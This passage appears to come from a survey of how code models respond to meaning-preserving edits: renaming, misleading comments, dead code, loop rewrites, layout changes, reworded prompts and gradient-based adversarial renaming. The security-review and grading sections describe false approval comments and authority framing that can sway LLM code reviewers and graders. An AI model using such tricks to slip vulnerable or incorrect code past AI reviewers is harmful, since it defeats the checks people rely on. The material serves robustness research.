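The researchers then had comments written from the buggy code instead. These did not help and sometimes lowered scores slightly. CodeT5+, when trained on examples without comments, scored 2.9% with them and 3.3% without. The comments that helped did not match the buggy code. Comments written from that code may describe it accurately, but they describe the bug as if it were intended.

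This experiment probably overstates how much comments can help in practice. GPT-3.5 had seen the fix, so its sentence on how the method works could reveal part of it. When Vitale and colleagues dropped that sentence from both training and testing, CodeT5+ still scored roughly 6.2%, compared with 3.3% without comments, a relative increase of 91%. The remaining sentences could also have revealed part of the fix. But real comments can supply the same kind of information. In one of their examples, a developer's comment explains that the method empties a queue and notifies nearby devices of the change. The buggy code lacks the notification, and nothing in the code itself indicates that it should be added.

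Real comments also go out of date. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) used a classifier to look for comments that didn't match their code. It flagged 15.05% of human-written reference comments and at most 4% of those written by six language models. The classifier makes errors, so these figures are rough estimates. They also measure only agreement with the code, so a comment that a model writes from buggy code could still count as a match.

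### Security review

False comments have done much less damage in security review. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one vulnerability, and varied only the comments. Some versions had no comments, some had accurate ones, and others had false assurances, such as that a security team had already approved the code. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, reviewed the programs.

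The main set of false assurances changed detection rates by between −5 and +4 points compared with no comments, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Thornton suggests that reviewers recognise known patterns of vulnerable code, which a comment doesn't alter, whereas CodeCrash requires open-ended reasoning about what a program does. Thornton's models were also generally newer than those in CodeCrash, though both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B.

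Thornton's experiment used 100 programs per model, so it could easily have missed a real effect of a few points. All the programs were vulnerable, so it couldn't show whether comments changed the rate of false alarms. Thornton also wrote the comments in advance, without adjusting them to any model, so the result doesn't cover adaptive attacks like those in *ALIBI* (2026). There, the attacker has ten ways of presenting a false claim of safety, and six of them add invented evidence such as test results.

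Deleting all comments before review made the weaker models perform worse, apparently because they lost useful context. Giving the models the findings of a conventional code scanner worked better, and they detected 96.9% of vulnerabilities. The test favoured this approach because Thornton had checked beforehand that such scanners could detect every vulnerability in the set.

Text outside the code can have larger effects. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same programs with either reassuring or alarming text. For example, they attributed the same code to a principal security engineer or to a junior developer. They measured susceptibility using the differences in detections and false alarms between the two versions. It averaged 18.4% for the author's status, 23.5% for an earlier verdict on the code and 33.2% for the wording of the task.

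These gaps are not directly comparable with Thornton's, because Shahriar and colleagues compared two opposite messages, which should produce a bigger difference than comparing one message with none. They also included safe programs, and found that alarming text raised detections and false alarms by nearly equal amounts. The models reported vulnerabilities more often but did not get better at telling vulnerable programs from safe ones. When the models switched from "safe" to "vulnerable", they often failed to identify the flaw.

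#### Smart contracts without their comments

The most dramatic result comes from smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Alves and Henriques (2026), in *Robustez de LLMs na Detecção de Vulnerabilidades em Contratos Inteligentes*, used a public collection of 143 contracts with 207 labelled vulnerabilities. They removed the comments, renamed the identifiers to labels such as `x001`, or did both. A model had to name the right type of vulnerability and the exact line. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms:

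| Model | Original | Renamed | No comments | No comments, numbered lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.757 | 0.684 | 0.004 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.326 | 0.232 | 0.006 | 0.286 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.519 | 0.481 | 0.056 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.632 | 0.441 | 0.010 | 0.338 |

Renaming lowered the scores by 7% to 30%, and removing comments lowered them by 89% to 99.5%. The comments in the original files included the collection's own markers for the vulnerabilities, so a model could read much of the answer from them. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that the models depend this heavily on ordinary comments. A fairer test would have removed the markers from every version and then compared files with and without ordinary comments.

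Part of the collapse also came from miscounting lines. The models often pointed to blank lines or to lines near the right one. When Alves and Henriques put a number in front of each line, the models recovered about half of the lost score on average, even though the comments were still missing.

Numbering the lines helped most of the models even when the comments were present, so the fairest comparison uses numbered lines throughout. In the scores Alves and Henriques report for renamed contracts with numbered lines, removing the comments lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 0.553 to 0.385 and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.731 to 0.270. The four models lost 30% to 63% of their scores, which is large but far from total, and that loss still includes the effect of losing the markers.

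### Grading code

Models also grade code, for example when no tests are available. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 beginner contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed the existing comments, added new ones and asked six models whether each solution was right. The models wrote out their reasoning first. GPT-4o's results for Python, in percentages, were:

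| Added comment | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 63.1 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 | 51.0 |
| The author is an expert | 84.6 | 60.8 |
| The author is a beginner | 79.6 | 71.0 |
| A false description of the task | 60.5 | 82.5 |

As in the work of Shahriar and colleagues, the comments mostly changed how willing the model was to give a particular verdict. The average of the two columns stays between 71.5% and 75.3% in every row, so most of the effect does not show in overall accuracy. GPT-4o rejected about 40% of correct solutions that contained a misleading comment, instead of 15%. The words "correct code" swayed Llama 3.1 70B even more, raising its acceptance of correct Python solutions from 49.0% to 83.3% and of incorrect ones from 16.5% to 41.9%.

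A comment describing the task should count for less in grading than in repair. The grader already has the official problem description, so a different description inside the solution isn't evidence of what the code should do.

Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before it graded the Python solutions. A false task description then lowered its acceptance of correct solutions by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. The comment "correct code" still raised acceptance by 8.1 points, compared with 8.4 before. Writing tests also made the grader stricter even without added comments, cutting its acceptance of correct solutions from 79.7% to 63.8%.

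## Dead code, reordering, rewritten control flow and layout

A structural edit, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, usually leaves the existing names and comments alone, so missing or misleading ones can't explain a wrong answer. The model may know the code's usual form better than what the code does, or the edited program may be harder to follow. Most experiments don't separate these two explanations.

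### Extra text and extra steps

The edits differ in how much they add to the text, and to the trace, meaning the sequence of steps a reader has to follow to reach the result:

| Edit | Example | Text | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable branch | `if False: count = 100` | longer | one more check |
| Unused function | `def helper(): return 0`, which nothing calls | longer | same |
| Swapped independent statements | `i = 0` moves above `count = 0` | same | same |
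| Swapped `if` and `else` branches | `if a:` becomes `if not a:` and the branches change places | one more word | one more operation per test |
| Mirrored comparison | `0 == number % 2` | same | same |
| `for` to `while` | `while i < len(numbers):` | longer | longer |
| Loop unrolling | the last round of the loop moves below it | longer | about the same |
| Whitespace | `count_even( numbers )` | a few more spaces | same |
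| Line layout | a whole Java method on one line | shorter | same |

Unrolling needs more than one line to show. Here is the `while` version of `count_even` with its last round written out separately:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    count = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(numbers) - 1:
        if numbers[i] % 2 == 0:
            count += 1
        i += 1
    if len(numbers) > i:
        if numbers[i] % 2 == 0:
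            count += 1
    return count
```

The original `for` version takes 11 steps on [1, 2, 4], where a step is one run of a line inside the function. The `while` version takes 15 because it also sets `i` and increases it three times. Unrolling makes the text even longer but shortens the trace to 14 steps.

Longer traces are harder even in unedited programs, as GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score on the longer runs showed in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Longer text can also lower scores. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) added whitespace to the prompts of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Llama 3 8B solved 57.3% without the whitespace, and its score fell by 10.4 points at first and by 31.7 with the most padding. Whitespace contains nothing to misunderstand, but an `if False:` block adds far less text than a long-context test does.

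A fair control would match the amount of work. The `for` version also takes 15 steps on [1, 2, 4, 5, 7], and it still returns 2. If a model does worse on the `while` version with the short list than on the `for` version with the long one, the number of steps can't be the reason. For dead code, the matching control is harmless text of the same length. Mirrored comparisons and swapped independent statements don't need a control like this, because they don't add text or steps.

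### Dead code and awkward conditions

CodeCrash has two structural edits besides renaming. One rewrites the conditions of `if` and `while` statements in a roundabout way. For example, `if number % 2 == 0:` might become either of these lines:

```python
if (lambda: number % 2 == 0)():
if _ := (number % 2 == 0,)[0]:
```

The first wraps the test in an anonymous function and calls it immediately. The second puts the result in a one-item container and takes it out again. Few programmers would write either, and both add operations to the trace.

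The other edit inserts what Lam and colleagues call garbage code. In `count_even` it could look like this:

```python
numbers = 59
def count_even(numbers):
    def funct1():
        funct2()
    def funct2():
        funct1()
    count = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number % 2 == 0:
            count += 1
        elif print(numbers):
            temp = numbers
    return count
```

The two inner functions would call each other forever, but nothing calls them. The first line can mislead a reader who confuses the outer `numbers` with the parameter of the same name. The `print` call runs when a number is odd, but the line below it never runs. To see this, a reader has to know that `print` returns `None`, which Python treats as false.

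With direct answers, the 17 models lost these amounts on average, in percentage points:

| Edit | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Garbage code | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| Both, plus placeholder names | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.0 |

Rewriting conditions in strange forms lowered scores only slightly, which suggests that the models don't depend heavily on the usual appearance of code. On LiveCodeBench, the largest loss was 4.7 points, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and three models scored slightly higher. The average includes programs without an `if` or `while`, which had nothing to rewrite, so the loss among programs that did change may be somewhat larger.

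Garbage code did more harm, and unusually for CodeCrash, it did more on CRUXEval than on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues think the descriptive names in LiveCodeBench helped models keep track of what mattered. Another possible reason is that CRUXEval's functions are short, so the garbage makes up more of the text. Without a comparison version with harmless additions of the same length, it's hard to say how much of the loss comes from each of length, traps such as `numbers = 59`, and an inability to ignore dead code.

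The 14-point loss partly reflects the placeholder names. The separate average losses for placeholder names, conditions and garbage code add up to 12.7 points, only slightly less than the loss from combining the edits.

Lam and colleagues ran the reasoning models o3-mini (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on the combined edits. None lost more than 1.8 points on either benchmark, but they wrote between 1.5 and 2.4 times as much reasoning as for the original programs. DeepSeek-R1's average on LiveCodeBench rose from 906 tokens to 1,618. This is some direct evidence that the edited programs take more work, and a model that answers directly can't write out the extra reasoning.

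*Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) varies the number of dead lines added to a faulty program and asks the model to find the fault again. It uses only programs where the model found the fault the first time, so each failure is a change from the first result. However, the design cannot show gains, and some of the failures would occur even if the model were given the same program twice.

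### Loops and branches

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, report much larger losses. They tested nine models on output prediction with five kinds of edit: renaming a variable, mirroring a comparison, swapping `if` and `else` branches, converting a `for` loop, and unrolling a loop. They made up to two versions of each program for each kind of edit, with one edit per version. Most of the models could retry after a wrong answer, for up to five rounds.

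These are the LiveCodeBench scores of four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Original | Renamed | Mirrored | Branches swapped | `for` to `while` | Unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 33.2 | 38.0 | 31.7 | 28.4 | 26.3 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 76.6 | 58.5 | 50.7 | 49.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 81.0 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 55.3 | 29.6 |

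Scores on CRUXEval also fall sharply under unrolling, from 30.9% to 8.9% for CodeGemma and from 86.0% to 23.0% for GPT-5.2. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models lack a stable understanding of what programs do.

The numbers probably don't support that, at least for unrolling. The scores appear to be shares of all the programs in the benchmark, with programs that have no loop to unroll counted as failures. If about 30% of LiveCodeBench's programs had an unrolled version, a perfect model would score about 30%, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 scored 29.0% and 29.6%. The weaker models' results also fit this explanation, since all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score on LiveCodeBench, and between 25% and 32% on CRUXEval. If models really found unrolled loops harder, a 3-billion-parameter model and GPT-5.2 would be unlikely to lose about the same proportion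 of their scores.

Eight of the nine models scored higher on LiveCodeBench after renaming, but the gains from renaming may also be a product of the scoring. A program seems to count as solved if the model gets either of its two edited versions right, which would give models two chances instead of one. SemCoder solved 36.5% of the programs in some edited form but not in the original, but it had up to ten edited versions of each to try.

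Missing programs don't explain all the losses. GPT-5.2 solved 72.4% of the programs after loop conversion, so at least that many had a converted version. Gemini 3 had solved every original but now solved only 55.3%, so it failed on converted versions of at least 17% of the programs. The same comparison gives at least 5% for mirrored comparisons, which add no work, and at least 7% for swapped branches. Missing programs can't explain Gemini's drop after renaming, since GPT-5.2 got 98.5% right. That drop is hard to reconcile with Spiess and colleagues' finding that Gemini 3 Pro lost less than a point on CRUXEval when variables received familiar but unrelated names. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used random strings such as `uoWIfiQc`, and Gemini 3 lost 10.5 points on CRUXEval in their tests.

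#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In the study's other half, programmers read the explanation behind every correct answer on the original, unedited LiveCodeBench programs, without knowing which model had written it. Three people judged each explanation separately and then settled their disagreements. An explanation passed only if it correctly described how the program got from its input to its output.

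Llama 3.2, the smallest model, reached 55.1% of its correct answers through flawed reasoning. The figure was 50.0% for Mistral, 44.7% for CodeGemma and 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder, but only 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. In one such case, CodeGemma was given a function that checks whether a string is the acronym of a list of words. The function returns only true or false, so a model that misreads it still has an even chance of being right.

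High accuracy on the original programs can thus overstate how well a small model follows code. The two strongest models' explanations were almost always sound, although Orvalho and Kwiatkowska note that both models may have seen LiveCodeBench in training.

### Order and equivalence

Two neighbouring statements can change places if neither uses a value that the other sets. *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) states this rule for statements within one basic block, a stretch of code that runs from top to bottom without branching. Side effects can still make a swap change the program's behaviour. For example, two `print` statements may share no data, but swapping them changes the output.

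Since reordering adds no text and no steps, it would be an excellent test of whether models rely on surface form. Unfortunately, the clearest figures come from models that predate today's language models. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* measured how often three of them changed their prediction for a Java method, on collections of different sizes:

| Edit | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
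|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped statements, medium collection | 65.4% | 42.6% | 34.1% |
| Swapped statements, large collection | 64.4% | 41.9% | 26.3% |
| Unused statement, medium collection | 35.8% | 40.3% | 42.8% |
| Unused statement, large collection | 31.2% | 37.4% | 35.7% |

Changing the order disrupted code2vec far more than adding a useless statement did, but it disrupted GGNN less. Sensitivity to order evidently depended on how a model represented the program. These percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

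*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether models can recognise equivalent programs. The CETBench benchmark takes two programs that may solve the same task or different ones, applies a random series of edits, and has the model judge whether the results behave the same. Even simple edits lowered performance significantly, and further training on edited pairs improved it. The task is harder than output prediction because the model has to compare two programs over all possible inputs. The edits can also make equivalent programs look less alike, so a model that judges by resemblance would do worse.

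### Whitespace and line breaks

A single space can change the tokens a model receives, because tokenizers split text by how often character sequences occur, without regard to the programming language's grammar. In an example from *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), `.factorial` is split into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot has no effect on the program, but the tokens become a dot and the whole word `factorial`. When translating the original program into another language, the model made an error by naming a function `comb` and later referring to it as `combin`. It translated the program correctly once the space was added.

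Li and colleagues evaluated nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families on repair, summarisation and translation, and scored the results with tests. They applied 18 rules for adding spaces and six for changing the style of names, such as `count_even` to `countEven`. Average accuracy changed by between −2.9 and +0.3 points, depending on the rule. The largest average loss from a naming rule was 0.9 points.

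The most damaging rule puts a space after almost every operator in a Java program. It lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 8.3 points, but Llama 3 70B's by only 0.4 and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's by 0.1. Individual results changed more than the averages. On programs that a rule had altered, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B switched between right and wrong 6.1% of the time. Li and colleagues leave unaltered programs out of this measure, which avoids the problem with the unrolling scores. They also turned off random word choice, so the switches don't come from ordinary variation between runs.

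Removing layout altogether is even less harmful. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, wanted to know whether developers could save money by sending models code without its formatting, since companies charge by the token. A stripped Java version of the counting function looks like this:

```java
int countEven(int[]a){int c=0;for(int n:a)if(n%2==0)c++;return c;}
```

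Ten models were given programs in Java, C++, C# and Python, stripped of formatting, and had to fill in a missing middle section. In Python, only optional spaces were removed, because line breaks and indentation are part of the grammar. Stripping shortened the input by about a quarter on average. Accuracy fell by at most 4.2 points, for the small model Phi-3.5 in C++, and none of the falls was statistically significant. A few gains were significant, including GPT-4o's rise from 66.4% to 71.5% in Python. Each task included a detailed description of the problem, so the models didn't have to work everything out from the stripped code.

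Pan and colleagues then removed one formatting element at a time for three of the models. The scores of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o barely changed. Gemini 1.5 scored 67.9% in Java both with full formatting and with none, but 62.8% when only the line breaks were missing. Neither extra length nor lost information can explain this drop, because the version without line breaks is shorter than the fully formatted one and contains more information than the fully stripped one. Pan and colleagues suggest that half-formatted code is rare in training data, which would mean that unfamiliar appearance alone lowered the score.

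## Altered prompts and partial code in code generation

A code generation prompt may contain a docstring, the function's name and parameters, and sometimes the first lines of its body. Researchers change one of these, let the model write the rest, and run tests on the finished function.

For `count_even`, a request with a half-finished body could look like this:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
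    """Return how many of the numbers are even."""
    count = 0
    for number in numbers:
```

### ReCode's edits

ReCode was the first broad robustness benchmark for this task. Wang and colleagues took problems from HumanEval and from MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, and applied four families of edits:

- Docstring edits include typos, random capitals, synonyms, changes of tense, and a paraphrase made by translating the text into German and back.
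- Function-name edits include typos, synonyms and changes of style, such as `countEven`. The new name replaces the old one throughout the prompt.
- Syntax edits insert dead code, mirror a comparison, swap `for` and `while` loops, or rename the variable that appears most often.
- Layout edits add blank lines, replace spaces with tabs, split a long line, or turn the docstring into comments.

The last two families edit code, so the prompt includes the first half of the reference solution, rounded down to whole lines. The body of `count_even` has five lines, so the model would receive two, as above. This makes the task easier. CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest model in the study, solved 30.5% of HumanEval without the partial code and 54.9% with it. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the effect of syntax and layout edits against the score with partial code.

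They choose the edits at random, without looking at the model's answers, which separates ReCode from an adversarial attack.

### Worst-case scores

For each edit that involves a random choice, Wang and colleagues make five variants of every problem. The model has to solve all five to get credit. Suppose that, out of N problems:

- A is the number the model solves in their original form
- W is the number it solves in every variant
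- L is the number it solves originally but fails in at least one variant
- G is the number it fails originally but solves in at least one variant

The three scores are then:

- Robust Pass = W / N
- Robust Drop = (A − W) / A
- Robust Relative = (L + G) / N

If a model solves 50 of 100 problems, still solves 30 of them in every variant, and solves 8 of the other 50 in at least one variant, its Robust Pass is 30%, its Robust Drop is 40% and its Robust Relative is 28%.

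These formulas assume one answer per prompt. If the model gives n answers to each variant, Wang and colleagues group them into n sets, each with one answer per variant, and count the r sets in which every answer is right. Robust Pass with k attempts is the average over problems of 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For each problem, this expression gives the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen sets has only right answers.

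The score for a whole family of edits is even stricter, because a problem counts as solved only if the model gets every variant of every edit right. The docstring family has 38 variants, five for each of its seven random edits and one for each of the other three.

*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) uses ReCode's four families of edits and its worst-case scores to compare models that receive their input in different encoded forms. The gap between the models was largest for layout edits.

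### Results for the models of 2022

These are CodeGen-16B-mono's scores, in percent:

| Edited part | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, all variants | MBPP, original | MBPP, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5 | 12.8 | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| Function name | 30.5 | 21.3 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| Syntax | 54.9 | 15.9 | 57.1 | 3.8 |
| Layout | 54.9 | 35.4 | 57.1 | 40.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models were most sensitive to syntax changes, but inserting dead code caused almost all of the loss from those changes. On HumanEval, that edit alone lowered the score from 54.9% to 15.9%. Swapping loop types lowered it only to 53.7%, mirroring a comparison lowered it to 51.2%, and replacing a variable name with a random string lowered it to 47.0%.

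Dead code is a peculiar obstacle for a model that has to continue the program. Adapted to `count_even`, one of the failures Wang and colleagues show would look like this:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    """Return how many of the numbers are even."""
    count = 0
    for number in numbers:
        for _i in range(0):
            return count
```

The inner loop runs zero times, so the `return` never executes. But the text now ends like a finished function, and in the original case the model added only a blank line. To succeed, it had to leave the useless loop and continue the real one. That is harder than recognising that a block has no effect, so these losses shouldn't be read as a measure of how well the models understood dead code.

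Larger models did better in the worst case. Average Robust Pass rose from about 17% for the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen-mono to about 22% for the 16-billion-parameter version. Robust Relative also rose, from about 28% to 36%, which Wang and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. A simpler reading is that a model that solves more problems has more correct answers that can become wrong.

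All the models in the study (CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J) had between 1 and 16 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) later sorted edits like ReCode's by size. The three code models it tested were more robust to changes to single characters than to changes to whole words.

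### How much of the drop is chance

Worst-case scores can make a model look brittle even when the edits have no effect. Suppose a model has an independent 0.9 probability of solving each version of each problem. It passes all five variants of a problem with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Its Robust Drop is 34% and its Robust Relative is 47%. With 38 versions, it would pass them all less than 2% of the time. Even a model with a 0.99 probability of solving each version would pass all 38 only 68% of the time.

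A control similar to the one Zhang and colleagues used for exam questions is to repeat the unedited prompt as many times as there are variants, score those answers in the same way, and attribute only the difference to the edits. The average success rate can't replace these repeats because it doesn't show how consistently the model solves each problem. If a model has an independent 90% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it passes all five repeats on about 59% of problems. A model that always solves the same 90 problems in 100 and never solves the other ten has the same average, but passes all five on 90%.

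Wang and colleagues avoided this kind of noise by turning off random word choice. But if a model only just solves a problem, almost any change to the prompt, however trivial, can make it fail. More variants create more chances for this to happen, and the measured drop did grow as they increased the number of variants from one to ten. Comparing the back-translated docstrings, which had one variant, with the typos, which had five, is therefore risky. Dead code and mirrored comparisons had five variants each, so the large gap between those two is probably real.

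Asgari and colleagues recommend that robustness studies report confidence intervals and significance tests, and they list code generation among the tasks that need more work.

### Copilot and reworded descriptions

Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of a commercial product, the code-writing assistant GitHub Copilot, in *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*. They emptied 892 Java methods from open-source projects and asked Copilot to fill in each one from a one-sentence description. Then they reworded the descriptions by hand and asked again. The rewording was often extensive. Among the cases where Copilot's code changed, half of the new descriptions differed from the old in more than 70% of their words.

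Rewording the descriptions changed the code Copilot wrote for 408 of the methods, or 46%, though different code can do the same job. With the original descriptions, 112 methods passed their tests, and with the reworded ones 122 did, so rewording did no harm on average. But it did change the results for individual methods, since 98 passed both times, 14 only with the original description and 24 only with the reworded one. Of the 136 methods that passed at least once, 28% passed with only one of the two descriptions.

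Some of those switches could be due to chance, because Mastropaolo and colleagues called Copilot only once per description in each setting and so did not measure how often its answer changes when the description stays the same. Tests can also miss differences in behaviour. One generated method passed even though it shifted both two- and three-dimensional coordinates, while the developers' version shifted only the two-dimensional ones.

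Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measure how much a task description can be reworded before the resulting program behaves differently. They generate many rewordings of a task, sort them by distance from the original, and try them in order until one fails. Their two scores are the average distance to that first failure and the average distance of the furthest safe rewording, meaning that neither it nor any closer one fails. Models tolerated less rewording on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading, where parts of a program run at the same time. The models tested were old (Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B). A first-failure score needs a control for chance, because if every rewording had a 10% chance of failing regardless of its wording, the first failure would still come at the tenth attempt on average.

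### Why rewording is a weaker test than renaming

Researchers can run a renamed program to check that it behaves the same, but they can't check a reworded English description this way, and two descriptions rarely ask for exactly the same thing. Mastropaolo and colleagues judged that 25% of the sentences from one automatic paraphrasing tool had changed in meaning, and excluded them. For 90% of the edits sampled in ReCode, most of the five reviewers agreed that the meaning was fully preserved. One of ReCode's synonym edits turned a request for words "at least 4 characters long in a string" into words that "equal at least 4 character long in a chain", so a model that fails on the edited prompt may still be following it correctly.

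Rewording can also help by accident. *SPARK* (Taherkhani, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for averages in a spreadsheet-style file. The tests required a column called `key`, but from the original request the model kept producing one called `field`. When the researchers phrased the request as a question, the model wrote `key`. The new wording happened to lead to the interpretation the tests required, which is little evidence of whether the model understood either version.

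Taherkhani and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword the prompts and checked 500 examples by hand. They judged 96.4% equivalent to the original, but only 79.6% of the prompts reworded as questions. Some of the questions left the model free to decide which details to implement.

### Formulas that are exactly equivalent

*Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Sarker, Downing and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by rewriting only the formula in the request and leaving the English unchanged. For example, x = a^b becomes x + b = a^b + b. The two equations are true for exactly the same numbers, but GPT-4o wrote programs for them that behaved differently.

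Each rewrite applies a simple rule, such as adding the same term to both sides or multiplying and dividing by the same number. The distance between two formulas is the number of rewrites that separate them, from one to five. Sarker and colleagues generated up to 20 versions at each distance, ran each prompt five times, and compared the resulting C programs with a correct reference program on 100 random inputs. Without the reference program, a model that always wrote the same useless program would count as perfectly consistent.

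Their score is the share of versions for which the program is correct. Unlike a worst-case score, it doesn't fall just because there are more versions.

Every model's scores declined with distance in the main experiment. GPT-4o averaged 83.9%, or 87.4% when told to reason step by step. With that instruction, its scores also declined more slowly than in any other setup, by an average of 3.45% per rewrite, compared with 9.52% for GPT-3.5.

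Scores depended heavily on the type of task. Some prompts ask only for a program that evaluates the formula, such as one for the gravitational force between two bodies. Others require the model to derive something from the formula, such as integrating the force to find the energy needed to move one body away from the other. Averaged over the models, scores were 83.8% on the first type and 42.9% on the second. Rewriting the formulas lowered scores by about 8% on the first type and 30% on the second, relative to the original formulas.

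The larger loss may come from the extra work of cancelling redundant terms before solving the problem, rather than from models relying on the familiar look of a formula. The 8% loss is harder to explain this way, since the model could have copied the formula into the program unchanged. Newer models may have little trouble with either kind of rewrite. Sarker and colleagues also took the rewrites that had most harmed GPT-3.5 and applied five of them at a time. On the prompts that need reasoning, o4-mini, a small reasoning model, lost only 1.95%.

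As a remedy, they automatically simplified each formula before giving it to the model, which raised the average score from 54.1% to 74.4%. The test favoured this method because the simplifying rules remove the same kinds of redundant terms that the rewriting had added.

### Rewording as a way to get better code

SPARK turns the problem around and uses rewording to improve results. It collects solutions and tests from both the original request and edited ones, runs every solution on every test, and groups the solutions that pass the same tests. A group scores higher the more solutions it contains and the more tests they pass, and SPARK takes its answer from the top group. An older method, CodeT, selects in the same way but uses only the original request. The percentages of LiveCodeBench problems solved were:

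| Method | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, no selection | 61.4 | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| CodeT | 66.6 | 55.8 | 64.0 |
| SPARK with all 14 edits | 67.3 | 57.8 | 63.2 |

Most of the gain came from the selection, and rewording changed the result by only −0.8 to +2.0 points beyond that. The figures also do not show that these models are robust, because right answers to the other wordings can outvote a wrong answer to one.

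Some of the edits gave the requested function an unrelated or misleading name. Taherkhani and colleagues think this can help by stopping a model from reproducing memorized code. In one of their examples, changing `left_jacobian` to `right_jacobian` led to a more precise calculation, but the two names refer to different mathematical objects. A function's name is part of the request, so changing it is harmless only if the rest of the description fully specifies the task.

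### When the behaviour does change

A model could score well on all these evaluations by paying little attention to edits, which would be a serious fault when an edit changes behaviour. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) has models write tests for programs whose behaviour has changed. Many of the generated tests still described the old behaviour. Of the tests that failed on the changed program, over 99% passed on the original.

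## Adversarial attacks that search for the worst variant

An adversarial attack uses a particular model's responses to search for an equivalent program that makes that model fail. In most of the tests so far, the edits did not depend on how the model responded.

The search needs a measure of how badly the model is doing. Researchers use the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, write the attacker's goal as

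max L(w, q(x), y), over all q in Q^k

where:

- x is the original program, y is the right answer and w stands for the model's weights
- q is a sequence of k edits, including details such as the new name, and q(x) is the edited program
- Q^k is the set of all allowed sequences of k edits
- L is the loss.

Even small programs have too many variants to try them all. `count_even` has three variables, so a vocabulary of 10,000 names allows about a trillion ways to rename them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst variant is PSPACE-hard in general, which means that almost certainly no efficient method solves every case. Their proof starts from a problem known to be that hard, which is to decide whether any string is accepted by all of several simple machines that each read a string and accept or reject it. They build a program that stores the state of every machine, and an edit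 that advances all the machines by one symbol. The loss is 1 only when every machine accepts, so finding the highest loss would solve the original problem. That edit changes the values in the program, which renaming does not, so the proof doesn't show that finding the worst renaming is this hard. In practice, attackers settle for a bad variant rather than the worst one.

### Gradients and discrete names

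To attack an image model, attackers compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and shift every pixel a little in the direction that increases the loss. They can't change a name in a program by a small amount in the same way. A model typically stores each name as an index, say 812 for `count`, and looks up row 812 in a table of vectors. There is no row 812.1, and row 813 may belong to an unrelated name, so the gradient with respect to the index is zero almost everywhere and gives no guidance.

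Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, get around this by representing a name as a list with one entry for every name in the vocabulary. The entry for the current name is 1 and the rest are 0. Looking up the name's vector then becomes a multiplication, which has a useful gradient. One step of the attack computes

v′ = v + η∇J

where v is the list, J is the loss for the right answer, ∇J is its gradient with respect to v, and η is the step size. The new name is the one with the largest entry in v′. To push the model towards a particular wrong answer, the attacker computes the loss for that answer and subtracts the gradient instead. The gradient only estimates the effect of a full change of name, so the attack runs the model on the renamed program to check, and takes further steps if necessary.

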